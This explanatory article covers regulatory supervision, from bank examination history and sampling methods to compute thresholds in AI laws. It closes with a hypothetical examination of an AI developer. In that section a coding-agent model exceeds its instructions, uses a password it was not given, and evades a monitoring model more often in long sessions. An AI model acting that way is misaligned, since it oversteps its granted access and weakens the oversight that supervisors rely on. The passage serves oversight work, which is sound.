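# Supervisory Examination and Continuous Monitoring of AI Developers and Deployers

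## What regulatory supervision is

Regulatory supervision is government oversight in which officials have standing access to a firm's internal information and the discretion to require changes based on what they find. Governments use it mainly in industries where one firm's failure can hurt many people outside the firm, such as banking and nuclear power. It differs from writing general rules, which is regulation in the narrow sense, and from prosecuting firms that have broken them. Legislators have recently begun to apply parts of it to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

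### Access and discretion

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the combination of powers to gather information and discretionary authority to act on it. The information powers let officials read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at any level and ask for more data, even when no investigation is under way. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, gives a sharper test of this access, which is whether the agency may regularly collect non-public information without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Discretion lets officials choose how to respond to what they learn. They can offer informal advice, require a change in business practice, delay a product launch or move to formal penalties.

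Supervision requires more than access. A building inspector enters private premises but mostly checks them against a written code. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo treats such visits as an enhanced form of rule enforcement and reserves "supervision" for the work that goes beyond it. Michael Hsu made the same distinction in *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024), as acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that oversees national banks. He compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving, which takes more than staying under the limit.

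Scholars disagree about how far supervisors go beyond enforcing rules. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, compare two definitions from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The 1954 version listed eleven functions, including requiring managers to correct unsound conditions and advising small banks on operating problems. By 2016, the Federal Reserve defined supervision as monitoring, inspecting and examining institutions to ensure that they follow the rules and operate "in a safe and sound manner". Conti-Brown and Vanatta object that the later wording reduces supervisors to checkers of compliance. That reading is probably too harsh, because a bank can follow every rule and still be unsafe, and somebody has to judge when it is. Tarullo (2022), in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, emphasizes the same standard. US law lets the agencies prohibit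 "unsafe or unsound" practices, which can include almost anything that materially affects a bank's finances.

### One bank under five kinds of oversight

Suppose a mid-sized bank called Marlow decides to double its lending to office builders. To win business quickly, its loan officers stop asking for current valuations of the buildings that secure the loans. The borrowers pay on time for two years. Then rents fall, many borrowers default, and the buildings turn out to be worth far less than the loans.

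Under a fixed rule, Marlow must hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) equal to a set share of its loans, and must report the ratio every quarter. Officials who check the reports see a compliant bank for two years, because the books show the loans at full value while borrowers are paying, and the ratio drops only when borrowers default.

A licensing authority examined Marlow closely eleven years earlier, when its founders applied for a charter. It would do so again only if the bank needed a new permission, such as approval for a merger. If Marlow applied that summer, officials might discover the missing valuations and refuse.

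Marlow also hires and pays a private auditor, who tests after the end of the year whether the accounts are fair. A careful auditor who samples loan files may well spot the gap, about fourteen months after the lending began. The auditor can press for a larger provision against losses or qualify the audit opinion, but cannot order Marlow to lend differently.

Investigators open a case in the third year, after the defaults or a complaint from a former employee, when the money is already gone. They can compel documents and testimony and punish those responsible, and they will probably reconstruct the episode more fully than anyone else.

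A supervisor keeps watch on Marlow through monthly loan data, other reports, meetings and on-site observation, which together are called continuous monitoring. By April, the growth in office lending stands out. The supervisor then begins an examination, a review with a limited scope, in this case office lending. Examiners read sixty loan files, question the loan officers and find that twenty-two files lack a current valuation. Marlow still meets its capital rule, but the examiners write a supervisory finding, a statement that the bank must correct a named weakness. US bank regulators call this a "matter requiring attention". During remediation, Marlow fixes its lending procedure and the examiners later check that the fix works. If the managers stall, the supervisor can take enforcement action, such as a formal order, a fine or a restriction on new lending.

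The example favours supervision because Marlow's problem is a practice that outsiders cannot see. If its capital had fallen below the minimum, the quarterly report would have shown it at little cost, without an examiner's judgment. Even with access, examiners can miss a problem because they read the wrong files, or find it in the right ones and not pursue it.

### From closing banks to correcting them

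State governments in the United States employed bank examiners before the Civil War. Conti-Brown and Vanatta trace the examiner's authority back to English common law, which gave the sovereign a right to "visit", meaning inspect, any corporation it had chartered.

Federal supervision dates from 1863, when Congress created the OCC to charter and examine national banks. These banks issued notes that circulated as money, and each had to back its notes with government bonds lodged with the Treasury. The OCC's only remedy against a bank that broke the statute was to put it into receivership. As Tarullo explains, closing a bank over a modest breach would often have reduced the supply of credit, so the OCC could and did let violations pass. Examiners could also tell a bank to change practices that were imprudent but legal. If the bank ignored them, the OCC could take legal action only if the bank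 was also breaking the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it.

Early Comptrollers made up some of the difference by stretching the law. Nicholas Parrillo's *Bank Supervision and the Lost Century of Federal Administrative Law* recounts how the office used a power to appoint examiners by the day to build a permanent corps. It also judged charter applicants on character and business prospects, although Congress had listed only objective criteria. Hugh McCulloch, the first Comptroller, conceded in 1864 that the act's "spirit" supported this better than its letter.

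The assertive period lasted less than a decade. In 1871 an OCC examiner accepted a favourable loan from Ocean National Bank in New York in exchange for ignoring its unsound condition. The New York Clearinghouse, a private association of the city's banks, discovered both the loan and the bank's condition. It had reason to look because it routinely extended credit to its members. From 1872 the OCC appointed whichever examiner the Clearinghouse nominated for the city, and the OCC largely deferred to bankers until the early twentieth century.

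Congress promised "a more effective supervision of banking" in the title of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, quoted by the economic historian Eugene White, but supervisors still had few usable penalties. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), created in the 1930s, could at first only terminate an unsafe bank's deposit insurance, which would soon have closed the bank.

Congress added intermediate remedies in 1966, when it allowed the agencies to issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe or unsound practices and to remove bank officials. In 1978 it added fines and called for uniform examination standards. The agencies developed the CAMELS ratings from these standards, scoring a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank with a poor rating pays higher insurance premiums and must seek approval for new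 directors or senior managers. These changes gave an examiner's requests some weight even when nobody was considering closing the bank.

### Why banks have supervisors as well as rules

The agencies were also about to start writing many more rules. Until the 1980s they used minimum capital ratios only as guidelines. The first binding capital rule dates from 1985, and bank rules now fill half a dozen volumes of federal regulations. In the 1960s supervisors had in effect decided, one bank at a time, how much risk of bank failure the country would accept in return for more lending. Today the rules determine most of that, so Tarullo asks what supervisors have left to do besides check compliance.

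The answer starts from measurement. Officials who want to limit a factory's pollution can measure what leaves the chimney. Officials who want each bank to run no more than a 1 per cent risk of failure have nothing to measure, because nobody can observe that risk directly. Bank rules therefore limit stand-ins for it, chiefly capital and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash). The core capital rule has this form:

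required capital = *k* × (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Each *A* is the amount the bank holds of one kind of asset, and each *w* is the risk weight that regulators assign to that kind, based largely on past losses. *k* is the minimum ratio.

A bank can comply fully with such a rule while its actual risk grows. Under the first international capital standards, credit lines of up to a year had a weight of zero and longer lines a weight of 50 per cent. With *k* at an illustrative 8 per cent, $1 billion of two-year lines required $40 million of capital, and $1 billion of 364-day lines required none. Banks responded by writing a high proportion of their lines for just under a year. Regulators had presumably based the zero weight on a mixture that included many very short lines, so the new lines were riskier than regulators had assumed. The public could not see the change, but two supervisors at the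 Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported it. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has since heard that some banks offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them.

This kind of drift is hard to catch from outside because banks are opaque and can change their business quickly. A balance sheet shows the total of a bank's property loans but not how carefully the bank chose them, and a badly chosen loan may perform well until the economy weakens. A bank can also move money into a new line of business much faster than a manufacturer can retool a plant. Someone inside the bank has to judge whether a lawful practice is defeating the purpose of the rule. Supervisors can also respond to a new product while regulators are still learning enough about it to write a rule.

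On this account, supervisors protect a balance that the rule-makers have already struck. Tarullo concludes that they should not quietly raise a requirement that a rule already sets, though they have to strike the balance themselves where no rule applies. Conti-Brown and Vanatta give discretion a larger role. They see supervision as a continuing negotiation between officials and bankers over the financial system's residual risk, which the government ends up bearing, and doubt that any set of rules can settle it permanently. The history supports them, in that examiners exercised discretion for more than a century before most of the rules existed. Tarullo's version is easier to use as a standard, because one can ask which rule's purpose a supervisory demand protects.

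### Why examiners look at risk management first

Examiners who doubt a bank's loans usually start with its risk management instead of revaluing each loan. Risk management consists of the limits, models, reviews and reporting lines through which a firm detects and controls its own risks. At Marlow, examiners would first ask how loan officers could skip the valuations without anyone stopping them, and then ask what the offices are worth.

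Scale is part of the reason. The five largest US bank holding companies had combined assets of about $13.2 trillion in 2024, and no team of examiners could remake all their lending decisions. A sound procedure also applies to future loans, which examiners cannot yet review. Capital rules depend on sound procedures too, because regulators set risk weights assuming that banks choose their borrowers competently. For instance, the 50 per cent weight for a first mortgage on a home applies only if the bank made the loan under prudent standards.

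Tarullo argues that supervisors who demand more capital for every weakness in risk management, or regulators who write blunter rules for all banks, may restrain sound lending more than fixing the weak procedure would. Starting with risk management also leaves the daily running of the bank to its managers.

A known weakness of this approach is that examiners can become absorbed in a bank's procedures and lose sight of its actual position, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023. In 2025 the US banking agencies shifted their examiners' focus from process and documentation to "material financial risks". Tarullo grants that examiners had sometimes insisted on a supposed best practice when a bank's own method worked as well, but calls the new policy badly misguided. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the "process" that examiners now play down includes checking the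 models banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. This objection is hard to answer, because a faulty model can make a bank's capital look healthy, and an examiner who reads only the capital figure will not detect the fault.

### Supervisors outside banking

Bank examiners have counterparts across government. Van Loo calls them "regulatory monitors" and surveyed their legal powers and numbers at all nineteen large US federal regulators. Congress has extended these powers since the Civil War, often after a scandal or disaster. Federal meat inspection followed Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle*, and the routine examination of payday lenders and mortgage servicers followed the 2008 financial crisis. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig sank in 2010, the Department of the Interior replaced the responsible agency with three new ones and later doubled the number of offshore energy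 inspectors.

Van Loo likens monitors to police officers on patrol and an agency's enforcement lawyers to prosecutors. In some respects monitors have broader powers than police. Police generally need a warrant or probable cause to enter private premises, but an environmental inspector can enter without suspicion under a neutral inspection plan. Monitors in many agencies also investigate, negotiate settlements and submit formal charges. Some request changes to a firm's internal procedures even when the firm's conduct was not clearly illegal. The public sees little of this work, and courts often cannot review it.

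Specialists in banking object to including bank examiners in this wider class. Tarullo finds few parallels to bank supervision elsewhere in government, and Conti-Brown and Vanatta think that monitoring is only part of it. They disagree with Van Loo less than they seem to. Many federal regulators can get access to firms without suspecting wrongdoing, but fewer have broad discretion to demand changes in lawful conduct, and bank examiners have an unusual amount of it. Because agencies hold these powers to different degrees, any proposal to supervise a new industry has to specify how much of each its officials would have.

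### Developers, deployers and internal deployment

In AI, the organisations that might come under supervision are frontier developers and deployers, and the same company can be both. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Wills gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Legal definitions usually rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because legislators can set a numerical threshold for it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applicants or a hospital that uses one to read scans.

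Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release. For example, engineers may write software with a new model while customers still have the previous one. Outside researchers cannot test a model until the public can use it. Wills, who favours supervising frontier developers, expects that supervisors could observe this internal use and would also learn of unannounced advances in capability.

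## Which firms are supervised, and how closely

Lawmakers have to decide which firms to supervise, and supervisors have to decide how much time to spend on each. In banking, the first decision depends mostly on a firm's legal status. The Federal Reserve supervises every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank), whatever its size. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under its supervision only during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when they became bank holding companies. Nobody needs a charter to train an AI model, so AI laws have to define the covered firms another way. Most use computing power and money as rough measures of how dangerous a developer's models could be.

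### Size, condition and examination intervals

Bank supervisors decide how closely to supervise a bank based on its size, complexity and condition. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) describes how the Federal Reserve did this between 1998 and 2014. By the end of that period, holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets faced enhanced supervision, and those with more than $50 billion also came under a framework for large institutions. The Federal Reserve had to examine most companies at least once a year, but it could wait two years if a company had less than $10 billion in assets, a simple business and a satisfactory rating. In practice, it examined large companies about four times a year and smaller ones less than once a year.

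Suppose Marlow, the bank with the missing valuations, has $6 billion in assets and a rating of 2. Its examiners are due every second year. If the missing valuations lower its rating to 3, the examiners must come every year, even though the bank has not grown.

### How supervisors divide their hours

Eisenbach and colleagues matched the time records of Federal Reserve supervisors to the size, rating and later condition of about 770 holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets. Supervisors spent an average of about 6,900 hours a year on each company above $10 billion and about 300 on each smaller one. Among companies with the same rating, hours rose almost in proportion to assets. A company rated 3 received about 3.7 times the hours of a company of the same size rated 1. The direction of these differences is more certain than their exact size, because Liberty Street Economics' *The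 Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016) reported much smaller ones from an earlier version of the study: 62 per cent more hours for a bank twice the size, and 66 per cent more for one rated 3 instead of 1.

It is harder to tell whether the hours do any good. Supervisors spend the most time on banks already in trouble, so a simple comparison shows no link between hours and later distress. The economists instead looked for differences in hours that did not come from a bank's own condition. For example, trouble at some banks in a Federal Reserve district draws staff away from the others, and hours at small banks cluster in years when an examination is due. The largest bank in a district also gets more attention than a similar bank that is not the largest in its own district.

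They fitted these differences to a model of the following form:

probability of distress next year = Φ[(*r* − *γ*(log *H* − *α* log *A*)) / *σ*]

*H* is the hours supervisors spend on the bank, *A* is its assets and *r* is its own riskiness. *γ* measures how strongly supervision reduces risk, *σ* is the typical size of random shocks, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) converts the result into a probability. *α* measures how fast the necessary hours grow with the bank's size. The estimate is about 0.6, so a bank 10 per cent larger needs only about 6 per cent more hours for the same effect.

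Doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank reduced its probability of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 5.3 per cent. For banks already rated 4 or 5, the reduction was 8 percentage points. "Severe stress" means failure or a rating of 4 or 5, and supervisors assign those ratings, so the measure is not fully independent. However, extra hours also reduced the likelihood of very low profits, which supervisors do not decide.

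Supervisors' hours are limited, so more time for one bank usually means less for another. After 2008 the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half. Hours at large banks rose by about 90 per cent, while hours at small ones fell by more than 20 per cent, after adjusting for size and rating. If supervisors had worked the same total hours without favouring large banks in this way, small banks' probability of severe stress would have been an estimated 1.1 percentage points lower, and large banks' 0.12 points higher.

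The shift raised the average probability of severe stress by about 0.9 points if every bank counts equally, but by only about 0.02 points if banks are weighted by assets. Whether it was a bad trade therefore depends on the weighting. Neither average includes the damage a large bank's failure does to the rest of the economy, and the economists do not call the shift a mistake. They do find that, in the model, supervisors could have reduced average distress by spending more time on weak banks.

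By their rough estimate, a 1 per cent budget increase at the three main federal agencies would cost about $47 million and avoid about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The benefit figure is probably too high, because the calculation applies the average effect per bank to all bank assets, and the largest banks hold most of those assets and fail much less often.

### Compute and money as triggers for AI developers

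AI laws usually use training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, as the first test of which developers they cover. A developer can estimate this total before training begins, so a law can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The US laws then use a financial test to place the strictest duties on developers that can afford them.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Financial test for the strictest duties |
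|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
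| California AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | 10²⁵ | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

The higher compute figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, as MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains. The two tiers in SB 53 are partly a response to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which he rejected because he thought it left out risks from small developers. SB 53 therefore requires transparency reports from every frontier developer and reserves other duties for large ones. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

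New York has changed its financial test for large developers, and California may change its own in the opposite direction. The RAISE Act as first signed counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses revenue instead, following California's SB 53. AB 1 would return California to a spending test, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which supports the bill, reports that it would also lower the compute threshold.

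WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on 6 July 2026. In Congress, the proposed *FRONTIER Act* also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A separate federal discussion draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and could make much of the table obsolete.

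Unlike a bank's rating, these triggers place a developer in the stricter tier because of its size, not because it has a record of careless testing. A supervisor could still use such a record to decide how to divide its time among firms in the same tier.

### Calculating the compute of one model

Suppose a developer called Calder trains a model with 300 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual approximation is:

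training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

= 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Calder's model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the thresholds in the EU AI Act and AB 1 but below those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

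Calder then uses another 7 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The state laws count this later training too. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois total includes fine-tuning and other material modifications. The model's total is now 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, above every threshold in the table. If Calder earned $200 million last year and spent $150 million on frontier research, AB 1 would treat it as a large developer, but the three enacted state laws would not.

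Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the approximation should count only those. If Calder's model used 30 billion of its 300 billion parameters for each token, the first training run would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below all five thresholds.

### Where the triggers miss

A model can therefore be capable without passing a compute threshold. Better training data can also make this possible, as can distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended definition omits them. The EU has a more general remedy. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, officials can directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.

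The same committee analysis shows that California legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. SB 53 does require an annual review of its definitions, according to ZwillGen, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of covered companies among the decisions California still faces in carrying out the law. Lowering the threshold, as AB 1 would, would cover more capable models but also more developers, leaving a supervisor with a fixed staff fewer hours for each. Designation is a better way to handle occasional exceptions, provided that officials can learn about models they do not yet supervise.

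Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses 10²² more to fine-tune away its safeguards. The result may still count as a frontier model, because the original training is part of the total. However, New York defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and this company has used very little. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less explicit, though a court would probably read it the same way. The original developer remains covered but no longer controls the copy. Two companies could also cross the threshold between them without either becoming a frontier developer in New York, if one released a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other added 3 × 10²⁵.

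A developer's home country matters less in law than in practice. From January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois. A large frontier developer in Paris that sells its model to customers in Chicago would therefore be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard, because leading developers will operate in all three states. The argument is convincing for companies that want American customers. A foreign developer that only posts its model online, with no staff or assets in the United States, has much less reason to cooperate, and state officials have no practical way to inspect its offices.

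The last hard case is a company that never releases its best model. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so the Act largely doesn't cover a model kept inside the company. New York and Illinois define a frontier developer by what it trains, so their laws cover a company before it releases anything. Large developers must also send officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

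The revenue test is the weak point because an investor-funded company with no sales may train a very powerful model and still not count as large, unless its affiliates have enough revenue. AB 1's spending test would include such a company if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. The bill would also require developers to assess a frontier model before using it internally.

### Selecting deployers by sector and use

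These triggers do little to identify which deployers to supervise. A hospital that buys access to a model has used no training compute. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. Revenue would be a poor substitute, because it would select a supermarket chain with a recipe chatbot ahead of a small lender that uses AI to refuse loans.

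There are also far too many deployers to supervise each one as closely as a bank. If a supervisor gave each of 10,000 deployers the roughly 300 hours a year that the Federal Reserve spent on a smaller holding company, it would need about 1,600 full-time staff for this work alone. Most of that work would be wasted, since many deployers use AI for tasks such as summarising meetings, where errors are usually easy to correct.

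It makes more sense to select firms by sector and then systems by use. Bank and insurance supervisors already have access to the firms in their sectors and know which decisions can seriously harm customers. Within a bank, they can examine the system that scores loan applicants and skip the one that summarizes meetings. The EU AI Act similarly has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. A firm's size and condition can then determine how often examiners return, as they do for banks.

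Supervisors who select firms by their use of AI need to know what each firm does with it, and a firm's uses can change without any new purchase. A bank might buy a chatbot to draft letters and later let its staff use it to judge hardship claims. A firm may also describe a system as advisory when its employees almost always follow the advice. Supervisors would therefore need an up-to-date list of uses from each firm, and would have to check some entries against what employees actually do.

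## How an examination is carried out

Examiners usually review a small bank's whole business at once, as it stood on a particular date. They examine the largest banks one subject at a time over the year. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017), a study of the New York Fed's supervisors, distinguishes two kinds of single-subject review. In a target examination, examiners compare a firm's practice with a standard. In a discovery examination, they mainly want to learn how an activity works. The review of Marlow's office lending is a target examination.

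In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu writes that bank examinations involve teams of up to a dozen people and can take six to twelve weeks. The examiners may come from a larger permanent team. In 2014 the New York Fed assigned between 8 and 21 staff to each of the largest firms it supervised, and added an average of nine specialists in particular risks.

### Scope, documents and interviews

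Examiners plan the review using information the agency already has, such as earlier findings and customer complaints. According to the OCC's examiner handbook, *Bank Supervision Process*, they also ask managers what has changed in the bank's operations, controls and staff. They then send a request letter, read the bank's reply and write a scope memo, which sets out the questions to answer, the procedures to follow and each examiner's task.

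At Marlow, the examiners want to know whether loan officers obtain a current valuation before each office loan, and who would notice if they did not. They ask for the lending policy, the internal auditors' reports on lending, the minutes of the credit committee and a list of every office loan. The list matters most because they will choose loan files from it. If Marlow's officers also skip valuations for shops, an examination limited to office loans will miss it unless somebody thinks to widen the review.

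On the first day the examiner in charge meets the managers to explain the scope and confirm that the right staff will be available. The examiners then compare the bank's written policy with what its employees say they do. They often put the same question to several people, because conflicting answers can point to a problem. One useful question, taken from the New York Fed study, is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Marlow's head of lending might reply that every loan has a valuation, while a loan officer says the bank waives them for repeat customers. The examiners can then check the loan files to see who is right.

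### What a sample can detect

Examiners rarely have time to read every file. If a share *p* of all records is faulty, a record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such records are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one faulty record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of records faulty and a sample of 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The chance falls quickly for rarer faults:

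| Share of records that are faulty | 60 records | 300 records | 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% | 26% |

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) rearranges the formula so that examiners can work out how many records they need:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

*C* is the level of confidence examiners want, and *p* is now the highest fault rate they are willing to leave undetected. For 95 per cent confidence, they need 299 records if *p* is 1 per cent and 59 if it is 5 per cent. The sample size does not depend on how many records the bank has, as long as there are many more than the sample. Examiners must choose *C* and *p* before drawing the sample and keep to them afterwards.

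A bank can have faulty loans even if examiners find none in their sample. If all 299 files are sound, the examiners can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the bank's loans are faulty. At a bank with 20,000 loans, that could still leave almost 200. The calculation assumes that examiners recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, and 1 per cent of the loans are faulty, the chance of finding a fault in the sample drops from 95 per cent to about 78 per cent.

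The formula does not work when the firm chooses the records. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans, 100 of them faulty, and its credit manager sends the examiners 300 files that colleagues have already checked. The formula gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault, but the real chance is close to zero. This can happen even if the manager is honest, because complete and tidy files are the easiest to find. Examiners therefore need to draw the sample themselves from a full list, and to check that list against the bank's accounts in case it omits some loans.

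Examiners may also have good reasons to choose files by judgment. In one of the OCC's worked examples, examiners check whether a bank has wrongly recorded troubled loans as still earning interest. They read the files for 24 of 100 loans, including all four in the riskiest categories, and find that those four and one of the other twenty were recorded wrongly. A random sample of 24 would have included about one of the four riskiest loans on average. However, the examiners cannot conclude that 21 per cent of all 100 loans were recorded wrongly, because they deliberately included the riskiest ones.

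Marlow's examiners read 60 files and found that 22 had no current valuation. If they drew the files at random, between about a quarter and a half of the bank's office loans probably lack one. If they picked the files that looked worst, they have shown that officers skip valuations, but not how often.

### Draft findings, internal review and the report

While still at the bank, examiners discuss preliminary findings with its managers, who can correct factual errors or supply missing documents. The examiners write up their conclusions in internal memos, which more senior supervisors review. The OCC requires the examiner in charge to discuss significant findings with the supervising office before the closing meeting, partly so that examiners at different banks apply the same policy. If the managers still disagree, the examiners must describe the managers' position accurately to that office.

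At the closing meeting, the examiners present their findings and ask the managers to commit to corrections. According to Hsu, the OCC prepares its examiners for such conversations with rehearsals in which agency leaders play bankers and directors. The conclusions remain preliminary until the agency sends its written report or letter. Since April 2026, the Federal Reserve has told its examiners that the criticisms in the report must not differ materially from those presented at the final meeting. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) says that a finding should be clear enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and what a corrected state would look like.

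The OCC divides a finding into five parts: the concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the corrective action and the bank's commitment to carry it out. Marlow's examiners would not have to read the remaining office loans to complete their finding, because once they have identified the deficient practice, the bank is responsible for working out how far it extends.

Hsu writes that these steps make it hard to cut corners, as intended, but also hard to treat a small problem lightly. New York Fed teams often preferred a less formal inquiry because they could start and finish it sooner. In 2014 the teams for the largest firms devoted the equivalent of 25 full-time staff to examinations of single firms, 21 to these less formal inquiries, and 113 to routine monitoring and other work.

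### Examining several firms at once

The same teams devoted the equivalent of another 30 staff to horizontal work, in which supervisors examine one subject across several firms by sending each the same questions and comparing the answers. If examiners did this at Marlow and four similar banks, they might find valuations missing from 3 per cent of files at the other four and 37 per cent at Marlow. Marlow's managers could then no longer say that every bank works this way. If all five banks had the same gap, the agency might do better to write a clearer rule than to send five findings. It would also know that all five could try to sell overvalued buildings at the same time.

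Horizontal examinations also keep examiners consistent. Hsu recalls that before the 2008 crisis, the team examining each bank applied its own standards, and many teams believed their bank was above average. Agencies then gave more influence to specialist teams that compare banks on subjects such as liquidity and cyber risk. The Federal Reserve's annual review of capital planning, one of the largest horizontal programmes, covered 33 firms in 2016.

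The Federal Reserve has since become more sceptical of horizontal reviews. Under the April 2026 principles, the teams for large banks may conduct one only if a senior official decides that its benefits outweigh its costs. Guynn and Williams also tell examiners to measure each bank against supervisory expectations, not against the best practice among its peers. This is a reasonable precaution, because comparing banks can otherwise turn something one bank chose to do into a requirement for all of them. However, it requires the supervisor to have expectations that don't depend on what firms already do.

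### A worked example at an AI developer

Calder, the developer from the compute example, has trained a new model and wants 400 of its engineers to use it as a coding agent, with permission to change the company's code and start training runs. Calder's risk assessment gives two reasons for thinking that the model is unlikely to do serious damage. In tests, the model exceeded its instructions in only 4 of 2,000 tasks. Calder also has a monitor, a second model that reads the logs of each session and alerts staff to harmful actions.

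An AI supervisor could examine this assessment in much the same way as examiners reviewed Marlow's lending. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, recommends starting with the developer's risk-management process and repeating a test if its result is surprising. It suggests that supervisors should be able to see any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to. The scope here is whether Calder's evidence justifies giving this model these permissions. The examiners ask for the following:

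| Type of evidence | What the examiners request | What they want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The risk assessment and its drafts, internal criticism of it, the test plans and the record of who approved the rollout | Whether anyone challenged the conclusion or left out an unfavourable test |
| Logs | Test transcripts with the model's written reasoning, all 30,000 sessions from a six-week pilot with 100 engineers, and the monitor's alerts | Whether the model behaves in real work as it did in the tests |
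| Model versions | The version Calder tested, the version it will deploy, and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse requests | Whether the test results apply to the model the engineers will get, and what it can do when it does not refuse |
| Staff | The researcher who ran the tests, the author of the internal criticism, an engineer who handles alerts and the executive who approved the rollout | Whether they give the same account |

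The interviews matter as much as the files. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors can get no more done with a million documents than with none, and mainly need access to people. At Calder, the researcher mentions that she tested the model at the start of March. The training records show that Calder kept training it for three more weeks. An engineer adds that real sessions often last several hours, while the test sessions took about twenty minutes.

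The examiners repeat the test of the monitor because Calder relies on it to catch whatever the model does wrong. Calder's staff had planted 100 harmful actions in short sessions, and the monitor caught 93. The examiners plant 100 in sessions of several hours, using the version Calder will deploy. The monitor catches 61, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

They also draw 300 pilot sessions at random from the complete log. In two of them the model used a password the engineer had not given it, and the monitor missed both. That suggests about 200 such sessions in the whole pilot, but there could be as many as 600.

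#### Deciding whether a result is good enough

The examiners now have to decide whether catching 61 harmful actions out of 100 is acceptable. Bank examiners can refer to capital ratios, and nuclear regulators to the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. AI has no agreed equivalent. Krywko reports that auditors also have no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

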